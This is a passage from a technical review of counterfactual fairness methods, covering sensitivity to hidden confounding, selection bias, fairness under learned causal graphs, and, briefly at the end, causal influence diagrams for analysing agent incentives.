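L = h(A, G) + E_L

In the guessed model, which they call Model A (the letter has nothing to do with the attribute A), the noise terms E_G and E_L are independent. Model B has the same equations, but its noise terms have a correlation p, which stands for any hidden cause that affects both grades and test scores. The method has five steps:

1. Fit Model A and calculate each student's residuals, which are what remains of G and L after subtracting the fitted f and h.
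2. Train a predictor of Y that uses only these residuals, so that it is counterfactually fair if Model A is true.
3. Choose a value of p and fit Model B with that correlation.
4. Use Model B to calculate what each student's G and L would have been had their race been different.
5. Put these counterfactual values into Model A's equations, calculate new residuals, and see how much the prediction changes.

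The counterfactual unfairness score, or CFU, is the average squared change:

CFU = (1/n) Σᵢ (prediction from student i's real residuals − prediction from their counterfactual residuals)².

If Model A were true, the two sets of residuals would be identical and the score would be zero.

The analyst also sets a budget, p_max, the largest correlation to consider. According to Kilbertus and colleagues, the worst case with two variables always lies at the limit of the budget, so the analyst only needs to repeat steps 3 to 5 for a grid of values of p. A regulator can also use the resulting curve in reverse, by choosing an unacceptable level of unfairness, finding the smallest correlation that produces it, and asking experts whether that much confounding is plausible.

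With more variables, a grid becomes too large because its size grows exponentially with the number of pairs. The analyst also can't just set every correlation to the maximum, because some combinations are impossible. For example, if one noise term has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two can't be uncorrelated with each other. Kilbertus and colleagues show that this pattern becomes impossible above 1/√2, or about 0.71. They therefore use gradient ascent to search for the most unfair combination of correlations within the budget. This problem isn't convex, so the search may stop at a local maximum and understate the worst case.

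### The law school and NHS results

In the law school data, CFU rose noticeably as soon as p moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster. Negative correlations raised CFU less than positive ones.

The second dataset was a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. The researchers predicted employees' health from their race and their satisfaction with their job, their manager and the organisation. This model has three noise terms, so it required the optimisation method. The curve had much the same shape: it rose early, levelled off and rose slightly at the end.

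Kilbertus and colleagues suspected that a slight misspecification of the model caused the early jump in the law school curve, and that numerical instability caused the final rise. If they are right, only the gentle slope in between could reflect hidden confounding.

They also trained two ordinary predictors as baselines, one on all the variables and one on everything except race. Both scored worse than the fair predictor at every level of confounding in both datasets, but the researchers used a different measure for the baselines. For the fair predictor, they compared each person's real and counterfactual predictions. For the baselines, they measured how far the predictions differed from the fair predictor's on the real data. By that measure, even a predictor that gave everyone the same score would look unfair, although it is fair in every causal model. So the comparison doesn't show that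 the fair predictor remains fairer than the baselines under confounding.

### Why correlated noise should do no harm here

The two-variable case is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose Model B is true and its equations are linear:

G = gA + E_G
L = bG + cA + E_L

Because the noise terms are correlated, E_G helps to predict E_L. Write E_L = kE_G + R, where R is the part of E_L that is uncorrelated with E_G. Since E_G = G − gA, the second equation becomes

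L = (b + k)G + (c − kg)A + R.

An analyst who wrongly assumes independent noise will get this equation by regressing L on G and A. Both coefficients are wrong, but the residual, R = E_L − kE_G, contains only noise. Race affects neither noise term, so it doesn't affect R. A predictor that uses E_G and R is therefore exactly fair in Model B for any value of p.

For example, let g = 4, b = 2, c = 3 and k = 0.5. The regression gives coefficients of 2.5 on G and 1 on A, instead of 2 and 3. A student with A = 0, E_G = 2 and E_L = 3 has G = 2 and L = 7, so the residual is 7 − 2.5 × 2 = 2. Had A been 1, the student would have had G = 6 and L = 18, and the residual would still have been 18 − 2.5 × 6 − 1 = 2, because the errors in the two coefficients cancel.

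The same argument works for curved functions, provided the fitted equation for L is flexible enough to include the extra term k(G − f(A)). It also works for the NHS model, in which each variable depends on race and on every variable before it.

One likely reason the curves weren't at zero is that Kilbertus and colleagues fitted both models with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. The two models need different coefficients to fit the same data, so the penalty distorts them differently and the errors no longer cancel exactly. Functions that are too inflexible, or an optimiser that stops too early, could have a similar effect. The researchers' suspicion about the early jump may therefore apply to the whole curve, and a rerun without the penalty would be a good test of this.

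An exception arises when race has no direct effect on test scores (c = 0) and the analyst correctly leaves out that arrow. The regression then has no coefficient on A to offset the error in the coefficient on G. If half the students are in each group and E_G has a variance of 4, the regression gives a coefficient of 2.25 on G instead of 2. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises G by 4 and L by 8, so the residual changes by 8 − 2.25 × 4 = −1, and the predictor is no longer fair.

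But in this case we can detect the mistake from the data. Race affects L only through G, so dividing the gap in L between the groups (8) by the gap in G (4) gives the true coefficient, 2. Kilbertus and colleagues exclude this case because the correlation could be identified from the data. In models of this kind, then, correlated noise makes the predictor unfair only if enough data would reveal the correlation. If the equation for L can absorb the error, the predictor stays fair and every value of p fits the data equally well; otherwise, the fit depends on p.

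### Hidden causes linked to the protected attribute

A hidden cause undermines the guarantee much more if it is also linked to A. Suppose one group scores 10 points higher on G, with 4 of those points due to A itself and 6 due to family background. A model that omits family background attributes all 10 points to A, so its residual is G − 10A. Changing A from 0 to 1 actually raises G by 4, so the supposedly fair residual changes by 4 − 10 = −6. If the predictor gives this residual a weight of w, each prediction changes by −6w.

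More flexible equations would not fix this, because the data show only the total gap of 10, which could split into 4 and 6 or into 9 and 1. Kilbertus and colleagues' two models both treat A as unconfounded, so their method does not test for this error.

One could also dispute whether it is an error. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that race at birth is correlated with a family's education, status and neighbourhood, and ask whether a counterfactual should correct for these too. Someone who thinks so would want to remove all 10 points.

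Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow hidden causes to be linked to the protected attribute. Their measure, which differs from counterfactual fairness, divides a disparity into a direct effect of the attribute, an indirect effect through variables such as criminal history, and a spurious part that comes from common causes. The user sets a limit Γ on the hidden confounding. With two groups, Γ = 2 means that, among people with the same observed background, any given value of the hidden cause can be at most twice as common in one group as in the other. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. Γ is similar to Cornfield's ratio for the factor that might explain away the effect of smoking.

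For each Γ, Schröder and colleagues derive the highest and lowest possible values of each effect. These bounds are sharp, so no one could narrow them without further assumptions. They then train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst-case value of each effect below a threshold.

In one simulated dataset with strong hidden confounding, the direct effect was between 0.06 and 0.14 for an ordinary predictor, between 0.05 and 0.06 for a predictor trained to be fair on the assumption of no confounding, and between 0.00 and 0.01 for the robust predictor. The second predictor's bounds had a standard deviation of 0.05 over five runs, about as large as the gap between it and the robust predictor. The researchers also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a survey of US inmates. The ordinary model tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while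 the robust model predicted similar lengths. The true causal effects in the survey are unknown, so it can't show whether the robust model removed the right amount.

These guarantees depend on the chosen Γ, and in the simulations the bounds contained the true effect only when Γ was large enough. One common way to choose such a limit is to compare it with the strength of observed confounders, as *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* does informally to judge whether its limits are plausible. For example, if income shifts an estimate by a certain amount, an auditor might ask whether an unmeasured factor could plausibly matter twice as much.

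A sensitivity analysis also protects only against the error it varies, so varying the strength of a hidden confounder doesn't correct for an arrow missing from the graph. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated 10,000 credit applicants and built in direct discrimination by sex. Changing an applicant's sex along the forbidden path changed 43 percent of decisions. When they added a hidden confounder of increasing strength, the lower confidence limit for this rate never fell below about 21 percent, well above their 5 percent compliance threshold. But when they left the direct arrow from sex to the credit outcome out of the graph, the measured rate fell to 1.2 percent, the same as in data with no built-in discrimination.

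### Bounds that need no assumed strength

Even with the correct graph and no hidden common causes, the data may not determine a counterfactual, as in the example of Bob's income. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves that the individual-level measures behind counterfactual fairness can never be calculated from observational data and the graph alone.

In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) ask how an applicant with a given profile would have fared in the other group. They show that, for a causal graph without hidden common causes, the answer is unidentifiable if and only if the profile includes a variable that the protected attribute affects and that affects the prediction.

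Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of applicants with a permanent job and 30 percent of those without one, and ignores everything else. Belonging to a disadvantaged group makes people less likely to have a permanent job. The data don't show whether any particular member of this group without a permanent job would have had one in the other group, so Wu, Zhang and Wu's bounds use the best and worst cases. Had the applicant belonged to the other group, their chance of approval would have been between 30 and 80 percent, so the disadvantage is between 0 and 50 percentage points.

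If the law tolerates a gap of 5 points, these bounds leave the case undecided. In general the method gives one of three verdicts. The predictor is certainly fair if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, certainly unfair if the whole interval lies outside it on one side, and otherwise undecided. Wu, Zhang and Wu tested their bounds on simulated data with four kinds of profile:

| Profile | Lower bound | Upper bound | True gap | Verdict at a tolerance of 0.05 |
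|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.399 | 0.328 | Unfair |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.471 | 0.467 | Unfair |
| 3 | −0.082 | 0.147 | −0.038 | Undecided |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.374 | 0.145 | Unfair |

The bounds contained the true value every time. Profile 3 was within the tolerance, but the data couldn't prove it. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should accept this kind of inconclusive result as legitimate and not force a yes or no.

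Better use of the data can sometimes settle an undecided case. Suppose 40 percent of the disadvantaged group have permanent jobs, compared with 70 percent of the other group. Without hidden confounding, 70 of every 100 disadvantaged people would have had permanent jobs in the other group. At most 40 of these 70 have one now, so at least 30 must come from the 60 who don't. A disadvantaged person without a permanent job would therefore have had at least a 50 percent chance of having one in the other group, and at least a 55 percent chance of approval. The disadvantage is now between 25 and 50 points, which is clearly unfair. *PC-Fairness* (2019) finds the tightest bounds by searching over all causal models that fit the data, including models with hidden common causes.

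Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) also allow hidden common causes in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, where they apply their method to COMPAS scores for defendants in Florida. They measure the chance of a score above 5 out of 10. Their graph, partly learned from the data, has no path of arrows from race to the score, so the graph alone is enough, without any bounds, for COMPAS to count as counterfactually fair by race.

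They put the spurious effect of race between 23.5 and 27.7 percentage points. This interval is narrow because it mostly reflects sampling error in the raw gap between the groups, which was 25.4 points. The spurious effect equals that gap if race has no effect on the score. For age, where the graph constrains the spurious effect less, the interval runs from −26.1 to 31.6 points. Both are 95 percent intervals over randomly sampled models, so some models that fit the data lie outside them. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

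### Who gets into the data

Selection into a dataset can cause a similar problem even if nothing in the wider population confounds the protected attribute. Law school data, for example, contain only people who applied or enrolled. If both sex and grades affect who applies, selection is a collider, like a job offer that depends on either skill or connections. Analyzing only applicants can therefore create an association between sex and the noise terms that doesn't exist in the population.

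Suppose sexism costs women 4 points on their grades, and that many women with lower grades never apply. The gap among applicants might then be only 1 point. A model fitted to applicants would add 1 point to a woman's grade to compensate, although she would have scored 4 points higher as a man. Her residual would still be 3 points lower than if she were a man, and this would count as fair under the model.

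Fawkes and colleagues argue that this problem affects most of the causal fairness literature. The standard models assume that the protected attribute shares no causes with other variables and that the noise terms are independent. These assumptions imply that the men who applied, had they been women, would look on average like the women who applied. A randomised trial justifies this kind of swap because chance decides who is in which group, but the swap is much less plausible for applicants. They give the example of someone whose disability halves the hours they can work, but who still gets good enough grades to apply. Without the disability, this person would probably have been an exceptional candidate, but the standard model treats them as an average one.

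The assumption sometimes has a testable consequence. In the Adult dataset, drawn from US census records, women are so underrepresented that a woman in the general population is only 0.475 times as likely as a man to be included. For the standard model to be correct, every kind of woman would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, times as likely to be included had she been a man. But the dataset includes everyone in the census records who meets fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman who meets these rules is included with probability 1, so her probability had she been a man would have to be about 2.1, which is impossible. No standard model can therefore give the right counterfactuals for Adult, whatever its arrows and equations. The test catches only some violations, so passing it would not show that a model is right.

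In such cases, the guarantee ensures only demographic parity, meaning that predictions have the same distribution in each group. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor that is counterfactually fair under a standard model always satisfies demographic parity in the data used to fit that model. They don't extend their formal argument to race, because they think race's links to family circumstances make the comparison with a randomised trial far-fetched even for the whole population.

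Selection also affects fairness measures that need no counterfactuals. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 standard datasets and found selection bias in 85 percent of them. They also looked for labels that stand in for the real outcome, such as convictions used to measure crime, and for outcomes that the decision-maker's other policies affect, such as loan defaults that depend on the interest rate. Every dataset had at least one of the three problems.

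They then calculated how far common group fairness measures could be from the truth. They took a predictor trained on Adult to have equal error rates across groups, and allowed up to 5 percent of labels to be wrong and up to 5 percent of the population to be missing. Within those limits, the true disparity in error rates could reach the measure's maximum. Demographic parity was the most robust measure they tested, which makes sense because it doesn't depend on the outcome labels.

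## Can fairness be judged from a graph learned from data?

Most methods for dealing with hidden causes start from a causal graph that somebody has drawn. An organisation with plenty of data but no agreed graph might prefer to learn one with a causal discovery algorithm. But these algorithms usually return a set of equivalent graphs, and a predictor that is fair in one may be unfair in another.

### What a discovery algorithm returns

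The well-known PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if it finds the two variables independent, either unconditionally or conditional on other variables. It then looks for colliders, which fix the direction of some arrows. The GES algorithm searches for the graphs that fit the data best, with a penalty for extra arrows. Both return a partially directed graph, in which a link without an arrowhead could point either way.

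Suppose a university has five facts about each applicant, and the protected attribute is religion. A discovery algorithm finds that neighbourhood, school and birth month each affect the applicant's exam score. It also finds two links whose direction it can't determine:

neighbourhood — religion — school

These two links could point in four combinations of directions. The data exclude one of them, because if neighbourhood and school both affected religion, religion would be a collider and would leave a different pattern of independences. Three graphs remain:

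| Direction of the two links | What religion affects |
|---|---|
| neighbourhood ← religion → school | Neighbourhood, school, exam score |
| neighbourhood → religion → school | School, exam score |
| neighbourhood ← religion ← school | Neighbourhood, exam score |

Background knowledge can narrow the possibilities. If the university knows that neighbourhood affects religion, it can also conclude that religion affects school, because the opposite arrow would create the excluded collider. Christopher Meek published four rules of this kind in 1995, and discovery software applies them repeatedly until no more arrows change.

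### Which variables are certainly safe?

A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A doesn't affect. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find such variables when only a partially directed graph is available. In the paper's terms, a variable is a definite descendant of A if A affects it in every causal graph consistent with the partially directed one, a definite non-descendant if A affects it in none, and a possible descendant otherwise.

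In the example, exam score is a definite descendant of religion, even though the directions of religion's two links are unknown. Neighbourhood and school are possible descendants, and birth month is a definite non-descendant.

One can check three graphs individually, but a set over ten variables can contain millions. Zuo and colleagues therefore test the partially directed graph itself. A variable is a definite non-descendant of A if every route from A to it goes against at least one arrow. Every route from religion to birth month goes backwards along the arrow from birth month to exam score, so birth month is safe.

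To recognise a definite descendant, they use what they call the critical set. Take every route from A to the variable that never runs against an arrow and has no short cut, meaning no direct link between two stops that aren't next to each other on the route. The critical set contains the first stop on each of these routes. The variable is a definite descendant if either of these holds:

- A has a known arrow to a member of the critical set.
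- Two members of the critical set have no link between them.

For religion and exam score, the critical set is neighbourhood and school. These two aren't linked, so they can't both point into religion without creating the excluded collider. Religion must therefore affect at least one of them. For the same reason, every later link on the route from there to exam score must also point forwards, so religion affects exam score.

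If there were a link between neighbourhood and school, both could affect religion without contradicting the data. Religion might then affect nothing, and exam score would be only a possible descendant of religion.

Zuo and colleagues train two predictors on this basis. "Fair" uses only the definite non-descendants, which in the example is just birth month. "FairRelax" adds the possible descendants, so the university could also use neighbourhood and school, at the risk of some unfairness. Neither predictor uses the fair part of a descendant, as the combination I − 0.2N did with income in the tax example, because extracting it would require knowing the equations as well as the graph.

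### What graph errors cost

Zuo and colleagues tested these predictors on simulated data from random graphs with 10 to 40 variables. In the main experiment, they derived the partially directed graph from the true one instead of running a discovery algorithm, so the predictor Fair could not fail. In an appendix, they repeated the test with graphs that GES learned from 1,000 simulated people. The table gives averages over 100 graphs with 10 variables each. Unfairness is the typical difference between a person's real and counterfactual predictions.

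| Predictor uses | Unfairness, correct graph set | Error, correct graph set | Unfairness, learned graph set | Error, learned graph set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.264 | 0.616 |
| All except A | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.203 | 0.631 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants (FairRelax) | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.084 | 1.071 |
| Definite non-descendants (Fair) | 0.000 | 1.137 | 0.079 | 1.112 |
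| True non-descendants | 0.000 | 1.065 | 0.000 | 1.079 |

Requiring fairness increases the prediction error here much more than uncertainty about the graph does. A fair predictor built from the true graph has an error of 1.065, compared with 0.621 for a predictor that uses all the variables. Not knowing the directions of some arrows adds only another 0.07.

When the graph is learned from data, Fair is no longer exactly fair. Its unfairness of 0.079 is well below the 0.203 from just deleting A, but barely better than FairRelax's 0.084. Most of this unfairness comes from mistakes in the learned graph, and being careful about undirected links does little to prevent it.

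More background knowledge made FairRelax fairer. In a separate run with 10 variables, its unfairness was 0.075 when the researchers revealed the direction of 10 percent of the undirected links, 0.018 at 60 percent and zero at 100 percent.

The researchers also used a dataset of 395 secondary school students, with sex as the protected attribute and average mathematics grade as the outcome. In the learned graph, sex affected only weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. Dropping these four variables raised the error only slightly, from 3.49 to 3.51. The measured unfairness fell from 0.761 to zero, but this was guaranteed because the researchers calculated the counterfactuals from the same learned graph. With only 395 students, an algorithm may also miss weak effects of sex and treat too many variables as safe.

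### What follows if nothing causes A

For the student data, Zuo and colleagues assumed that sex (A) has no causes in the graph. They prove that A then has no possible descendants, because every link at A points outwards, and any route that starts with an arrow out of A and has no short cuts must continue forwards. The definite non-descendants are therefore exactly the variables that A doesn't affect in the true graph, so the predictor is the same one an analyst who knew that graph would build.

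This result supports causal discovery less than it seems to, because the assumption that nothing causes A also makes the graph unnecessary. Under this assumption, a variable can be statistically related to A only if it is a descendant of A. Under faithfulness, every descendant of A is also related to it. The safe variables are therefore the ones unrelated to A, and an analyst could find them by testing whether each variable is related to A, without learning a graph.

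Zuo and colleagues also assume no hidden common causes. If family wealth affects both school and exam score but is unrelated to A, the test against A still gives the right answer. If wealth is also related to A, the test will mark some variables that A doesn't affect as unsafe. Dropping them makes the predictor less accurate but not unfair, unless two influences happen to cancel. This holds only for the simple test. A full discovery algorithm may draw false arrows when there are hidden causes, and without the assumption that A has no causes, the predictor has to rely on those arrows.

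Selection is more dangerous. If the gap in the earlier example disappeared among applicants because so few women with low grades applied, grades would look unrelated to sex, and the predictor would treat them as safe.

Assuming that nothing in the data causes A is reasonable for sex at birth, since neither education nor salary can affect it. The assumption is harder to defend for religion, which people can change, or for disability, which a dangerous job can cause. Zuo and colleagues cite Kusner and colleagues' advice to treat any cause of a protected attribute as protected too. That makes sense for place of origin as a cause of religion, but treating someone's occupation as protected because it might have disabled them seems much stranger.

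Real data can also leave the direction of a causal link open. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran GES on the Adult census data, and it couldn't orient the link between gender and occupation. They accept both directions, arguing that occupations may shape how society perceives gender. But perceived gender is a different variable from the sex recorded in a census, and it is hard to see how an occupation could affect recorded sex.

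Monjezi and colleagues then generated artificial data from both versions of the graph and trained predictors without some of the features. Dropping features sometimes widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, by up to 0.15, when gender affected occupation, but only narrowed it when occupation affected gender. The arrow's direction alone can't explain this difference, because equivalent graphs can produce exactly the same data if their equations are flexible enough. The linear equations used to generate the data, or random variation, are more likely explanations.

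### An audit with error bars

Valério and colleagues don't build a fair predictor. They audit an existing one and try to show how much the verdict depends on the graph. Their method has five steps:

1. The auditor states some restrictions, such as "nothing causes race".
2. A program draws many new samples, with replacement, from the training data and runs a discovery algorithm on each.
3. It lists every graph in each resulting equivalence class.
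4. It fits a linear structural causal model to each graph and calculates each person's counterfactual.
5. For each graph, it counts how many decisions change, and then reports the average and a 95 percent interval across all the graphs.

The program also calculates how much the graphs disagree about each arrow. If an arrow appears in a share p of the graphs, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

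An arrow's uncertainty score is 0 if all the graphs agree on it, 1 if they split evenly, and 0.47 if nine in ten contain it. Averaging the scores of all arrows that appear in at least one graph gives a score for the whole graph.

Valério and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with a protected attribute A and two other variables, X₁ and X₂. They trained classifiers on X₁ and X₂ only. The table shows the results for logistic regression with 100 resamples. The switch rate is the share of people with A = 0 and a negative decision who would have had a positive one if A had been 1.

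| Restrictions | Graphs listed | Entropy | Switch rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.77 | 20.5% | 0–60.0% |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 109 | 0.37 | 57.9% | 50.0–66.7% |
| Fuller causal order | 100 | 0.15 | 57.6% | 50.0–62.6% |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 209 | 0.54 | 0.4% | 0–6.7% |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 100 | 0.83 | 18.4% | 0–59.2% |

Without restrictions, the average switch rate of 20.5 percent combines very different results. In many of the graphs, X₁ and X₂ affect A and not the reverse, so changing A has no effect and the switch rate is zero. In others, it is close to 60 percent. The average therefore doesn't mean that the classifier discriminates mildly, and the wide interval is much more informative.

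The interval isn't a statement of probability either. Three variables allow only 25 graphs, so the 327 must include many repeats. The resamples produced two equivalence classes, and the total reaches 327 only if 91 resamples yielded a class of three graphs and nine yielded a class of six. Those nine resamples therefore supplied 54 graphs, about a sixth of the total, because a class gets more weight just for leaving more arrows undecided.

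The fourth row is the most worrying. The auditor has wrongly forbidden the arrow from A to X₁, and the audit shows almost no discrimination, with the narrowest interval in the table. The entropy rises to 0.54, but an auditor who had not also tried the correct restrictions would have little reason to be suspicious.

### Why the intervals are so narrow

Moving from the second row to the third cuts the entropy by more than half but hardly changes the switch rate. This is expected in a linear model where nothing causes A, because changing A shifts each variable by a fixed amount, equal to the average gap the model implies between the groups.

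Equivalent graphs fitted to the same data imply the same gaps between groups, so they give each person the same counterfactual. Suppose one group scores 3 points higher than another on one test and 5 points higher on a second. If a person in the lower-scoring group belonged to the higher-scoring group instead, their scores would be 3 and 5 points higher, whichever test affects the other. Any remaining disagreement between counterfactuals must come from differences between the resamples.

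So once the auditor assumes that nothing causes A, the interval gives little information about whether the graph is right. The auditor also can't use it to check whether the equations are linear or whether there are hidden common causes, since every model in the collection makes the same assumptions about both.

The COMPAS results fit this explanation. Valério and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending among 6,150 black and white defendants, without using race as an input. For the causal graph, they required race, age and sex to precede all other variables and allowed no links among the three. According to the audit, 26.5 percent of the white defendants whom logistic regression predicted would not reoffend would have received the opposite prediction had they been black (interval 24.5 to 29.1 percent). For a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees,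 the figure was 28.8 percent (interval 28.8 to 28.8 percent).

An interval of zero width across the 352 listed graphs doesn't mean the answer is known to three digits, because decision trees split at thresholds, and slightly different shifts in a defendant's record often lead to the same prediction. Rho and colleagues' partly learned graph for the same county, by contrast, had no path of arrows from race to the COMPAS score. They were auditing the commercial score rather than newly trained classifiers, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other. Still, someone who relied on one graph would get a very different impression of how race affects predictions about these defendants than someone who relied on the other.

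In the Adult census data, entropy is a poor guide to whether the restrictions are right. Without restrictions, the audit favoured no discrimination by sex, but with great uncertainty. When Valério and colleagues required sex, age, race and native country to come before the other variables, it found unfairness to women with high confidence, yet the entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67. They suggest that rising entropy means the data don't support a new restriction. By that standard an auditor should doubt that sex comes before occupation, though it surely does. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the restriction removed unrealistic arrows the algorithm had drawn confidently, and left it to choose among plausible ones.

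This experiment used only ten resamples, and the paper reports 29 distinct classes but only 16 graphs for the restricted case, which is impossible because each class contains at least one graph. Fawkes and colleagues' argument about selection implies that no standard causal model of Adult gives the right counterfactuals, so a narrow interval across such models gives little reason to trust the result.

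### A coarser graph and a worst case

With dozens of variables, a discovery algorithm must run many independence tests, and its errors accumulate. Chikahara reduces the number of tests by sorting the variables into clusters and learning a graph over the clusters. For a physically demanding job, gender and nationality might form one cluster, with physical tests, medical tests, and education as the others. One cluster has an arrow to another if any variable in the first affects any variable in the second.

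The user chooses the clusters and must avoid creating cycles between them. If education affects one medical test and another medical test affects education, putting both tests in one cluster would create arrows in both directions between that cluster and education's, and the method's guarantees would no longer apply.

Clusters also complicate colliders. Suppose nationality affects one physical test and education affects an unrelated one. Both arrows point into the cluster of physical tests, but knowing the test results doesn't make nationality and education dependent, as it would if the cluster were an ordinary collider. The learned graph therefore has extra marks showing which independences hold. If these marks aren't enough to determine what to control for, the method splits some clusters into single variables and learns the graph again.

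Chikahara aims for interventional fairness, which requires the distribution of predictions to stay the same whichever value A is set to for the whole population. This is weaker than counterfactual fairness. If changing A raised half of the predictions and lowered the other half by the same amount, the distribution could stay the same even though every individual's prediction changed. Using this weaker criterion means the method doesn't need structural equations.

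Estimating the unfairness does require knowing what to control for, because anything that causes A could distort the comparison between groups. In the university example, religion could be caused by neighbourhood alone, school alone, or nothing. Each possibility gives a different estimate of the unfairness, and the training penalty applies to the largest. If the learned graph is right, one of these possibilities is correct, so the true unfairness can't exceed the largest estimate except through estimation error.

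Here too, assuming that nothing causes A removes most of the difficulty. With no causes of A to control for, setting A has the same effect on the predictions as observing it. Unless the user names some admissible features, interventional fairness then reduces to demographic parity, which can be checked without a graph. Chikahara's method is therefore most useful when A might have causes or some features are admissible.

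In simulations with 45 variables and linear equations, the cluster method had an average unfairness of 0.020, compared with 0.040 and 0.052 for two methods that learn a graph over individual variables. Those two methods were no more accurate in their predictions. With 15 variables, the cluster method's advantage was too small to mean much (0.060, compared with 0.069 for both other methods). These results support the argument that clustering helps by avoiding errors in large graphs.

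On the German Credit data, the method reduced unfairness from 0.173 to 0.065 compared with a predictor that used every feature, while the accuracy score fell only from 0.762 to 0.760. But Chikahara measured this unfairness with a causal graph from earlier research, because nobody knows the true one.

The three approaches promise different things, and they also fail differently:

| Method | What the user gets | What can go wrong if the learned graph is wrong |
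|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | A predictor that is exactly fair in every graph of the set | It uses variables that A affects |
| Valério and colleagues | An estimate of how many decisions would change, with an interval | The interval is narrow but in the wrong place |
| Chikahara | A predictor trained to keep the largest estimated group-level unfairness small | The true unfairness is larger than any of the estimates |

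A regulator judging a bank's existing model can use only the audit. A bank building a new model could use either of the other two methods. It would probably prefer Chikahara's if most of its data were related to A, because Zuo and colleagues' cautious predictor would have almost no inputs left.

### Can fit decide between the graphs?

An analyst could also give more weight to graphs that fit the data better. *CAUSALGUARD* does this for treatment effects, though its weights also depend on a language model's rating of how plausible each arrow is.

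How well a graph fits the data can help to choose between equivalence classes, but not between graphs in the same class, because standard scores give equivalent graphs the same value. Any preference among equivalent graphs has to come from the language model or other background knowledge, such as which events happened first.

The experiments are consistent with this. Replacing the language model's opinions with uniform or deliberately reversed ones changed the width of the intervals by at most 6.7 percent on small samples of real data, and by up to 38 percent on synthetic data designed to be ambiguous.

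Li and colleagues list *CAUSALGUARD* as a method for interventional fairness, but it doesn't evaluate fairness and would take some work to adapt. By default, it assumes that all other variables come before the treatment, as a patient's age and medical history come before a drug. When the "treatment" is sex or race, most other variables come after it. If no variable comes before the treatment, there is nothing to control for, and all the candidate graphs would give the same estimate.

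### Advice when the graph is uncertain

The shortcut for protected attributes doesn't help with recourse, which Li and colleagues studied in November 2026. People can't change their race, so the advice to rejected applicants concerns variables such as income and savings, which have many causes. Whether the advice works can then depend on the direction of a link that the learned graph leaves undirected.

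Suppose a lender looks only at savings, and a rejected applicant can change only their income. If income affects savings, earning more will eventually help. If savings affect income, perhaps because they pay for training, earning more leaves savings unchanged and the lender refuses again. When the data can't show which direction is correct, no advice works in both graphs. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

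Requiring advice to work in only some of the graphs avoids this problem. It backfired in the long chains of variables described earlier, but did much better in a simulated loan study with eight candidate graphs and 1,000 rejected applicants who couldn't directly increase their savings. When advice had to work in all eight graphs, only 19 applicants received any, and it worked for 17 of them. When it had to work in four of the eight, 202 received advice, and it worked for 186. The lower requirement probably succeeded because half of the candidate graphs had income affecting savings, as the true model did.

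The results depend heavily on which graphs get the most weight. In another simulation, Li and colleagues gave 80 percent of the weight to a wrong graph, chosen because it exaggerated the benefits of acting. When all graphs had equal weight, 205 people received advice and it helped 162 of them. When the wrong graph had 80 percent of the weight, 258 people received advice and it helped 38. When the true graph had 80 percent, 236 people received advice and it helped all of them.

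They suggest that future work could resample the data, as in Valério and colleagues' audit, and weight each graph by how often it appears. These weights would reflect uncertainty about which equivalence class is right. But the procedure lists every graph in a class once each time the class appears, so the graph in which income affects savings would always get the same weight as an equivalent one in which savings affect income.

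## How does a wrong diagram mislead an analysis of an agent's incentives?

Researchers who study agents usually draw a causal diagram from what they know about a system's design, rather than learning it from data. They then work out the agent's incentives from the diagram alone, so a mistake in the diagram carries over into their conclusions.

### Reading incentives from arrows

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, asked which variables an agent would gain from controlling. They say an agent has an intervention incentive on a variable X if it could get more expected utility by choosing both its policy and how X behaves than by choosing its policy alone.

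In the example of the mouse on the ice, suppose the location of the cheese has its own node. If the mouse could always keep the cheese on the right, its chance of finding the cheese would rise from 0.7 to 0.75, so the mouse has an intervention incentive on the location.

But the mouse has no way to move the cheese. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that the definition gives a chess program an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program can do nothing to cause it. They proposed a narrower concept, which Everitt and colleagues called an instrumental control incentive in 2021. An agent has one on X if, for every optimal policy, it could find itself in a situation where some alternative decision d gives

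E[U(X←X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here U is the agent's utility, o is what the agent observes before deciding, and X_d is the value X would have had under decision d. The left side is the expected utility if X took the value X_d while everything else responded to the agent's actual decision.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by splitting the decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. There is an incentive on X if the first copy affects utility. When X is the mouse's position, the first copy affects utility because switching it from right to left lowers the chance of cheese from 0.7 to 0.3. When X is the cheese's location, the first copy has no effect because the mouse's choice doesn't change where the cheese is.

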